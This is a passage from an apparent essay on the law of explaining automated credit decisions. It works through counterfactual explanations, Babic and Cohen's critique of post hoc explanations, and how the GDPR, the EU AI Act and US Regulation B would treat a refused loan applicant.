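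$$\min_{\delta \in A} \text{cost}(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) \le 0.20$$

Here $x$ is her current data, $\delta$ is a change to it, $f$ is the model's estimate of her risk, and 0.20 is the highest risk the bank accepts. $A$ contains only changes she could make, so it would include paying off a debt but not becoming younger.

In the GAM, her total of −0.4 gives a 40% risk, and she needs a total of about −1.39 to reach 20%. Raising her income to $50,000 or more would remove the 0.8 and bring her total to −1.2, which is still a 23% risk. If a missed payment stops counting after a year, waiting would remove the 1.0 and bring her total to −1.4, which is just low enough. So she should wait, but a notice that listed both low income and the missed payment might have led her to seek a raise instead.

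The advice can fail if one change causes another. Suppose the model also adds 0.5 for anyone who has been in a job for less than a year. Once the missed payment no longer counts, she would qualify if she stayed in her current job. If she moved to a job paying $38,000, her income would add only 0.44, but the new job would add 0.5. Her total would be −1.26, a risk of about 22%, and the bank would refuse her again. A program that changed only her income would leave out the 0.5 for the new job.

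The bank may also replace its model before she reapplies. None of these laws requires it to honour the old result or to find a change she could make. The Court of Justice came closest when it approved information about how different data would have changed the outcome, but that data could include her age, which she can't change.

### Are post hoc explanations insincere?

Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023) that lawmakers should be wary of requiring explanations from black boxes. They use "explainable AI" to mean fitting a second, readable model to imitate the black box, as LIME does. They call the resulting explanations "insincere-by-design" because the second model played no part in the decision. It is as if a bank manager refused a loan and then had an uninvolved colleague write a letter giving plausible reasons.

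Babic and Cohen conclude that such reasons are a poor basis for planning and may not be the ones that led to the decision. Such reasons also can't establish whether anyone deserves blame, which usually depends on why the decision was actually made. They also aren't unique, because a developer using LIME must choose how to measure closeness and complexity, and mathematics alone can't settle those choices. Babic and Cohen prefer readable models where suitable. They expect some to be less accurate than black boxes and want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly.

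Their objection, like Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong, is much weaker against a statement such as "Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan", which doesn't rely on an imitation of the model. The applicant can also plan around it as long as the model stays the same.

Gyevnar and colleagues argue that EU law values transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding companies to account. On this view, an explanation of CK's score would be good enough if it let her contest the score effectively, even if it left out most of the calculation.

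But a company can mislead people with true statements, so Babic and Cohen's point about blame still holds. Suppose a model would have approved the applicant if she had either a clean payment record or a different postcode. The bank could mention only her payment record, and she might never learn that a different postcode would also have got her approved, even though postcode may be closely related to race. Someone would have to examine the model itself to discover this, and the GDPR gives data protection authorities, not the applicant, the power to do so.

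The law does at least require explanations to be honest. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weights didn't match the decision, and the Court required the agency to explain how it had actually reached the result.

### Would AI2 satisfy these laws?

Kott and colleagues designed AI2 for operators, while most of these laws protect the people affected by a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives its user good reasons to accept an output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. AI2 mainly aims to make a system trustworthy, but a refused applicant needs it to be accountable.

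The bank could still use AI2's controls to produce a sensitivity report for her. It might show that her estimated risk would have been 20% without the missed payment and 23% with an income of $50,000. The report could satisfy much of the GDPR's duty if it was short and clear and told her which data the bank had used. It could also help the bank find its principal reasons under Regulation B. But a report that changed one fact at a time could miss two facts that matter only together, and a lender can't leave out a principal reason under Regulation B.

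A sensitivity report could supply some of the main elements that Article 86 requires, but not the AI system's role in the procedure. The applicant would not learn whether the loan officer could overrule the model or whether she considered anything else. If the officer had used AI2's weighted criteria, her weights would be part of the decision too, and the bank would probably have to disclose the important ones. BEUC also wants explanations under Article 86 to help people discover whether a company used biased data or failed to validate its system. Changing the inputs can reveal hints of bias, but not how the company tested the model.

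Article 13 fits better because it protects users like the officer. AI2's controls and confidence figures could help her interpret the output, although the supplier would still have to measure the model's accuracy and document its risks. Article 13 would not protect the military operators Kott and colleagues mostly had in mind, because the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

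Adopting AI2 could change which law applies. If the officer tries different inputs and makes up her own mind, the decision is no longer fully automated, and the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 instead of the GDPR. But if she nearly always follows the score, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the score itself may still count as an automated decision.

### Do any of these laws ban black boxes?

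None of these laws bans black boxes outright. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without a person, but it applies to a three-line rule list as much as to a neural network. Article 13 of the AI Act requires that users be able to interpret a system, but not necessarily that they be able to follow its calculations. Under EU law, keeping a model secret is harder to defend than using a complex one, because a bank can rerun even the most complicated model on altered data and report what changed.

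Regulation B comes closest to a ban on opaque models, because it requires lenders to name the reasons they actually used to refuse credit. Some American lenders use machine learning and identify these reasons with methods such as SHAP, whose results are hard to check on a large neural network. If a lender can't identify its principal reasons accurately, it can't lawfully use the model to refuse people credit, however well the model predicts who will repay.
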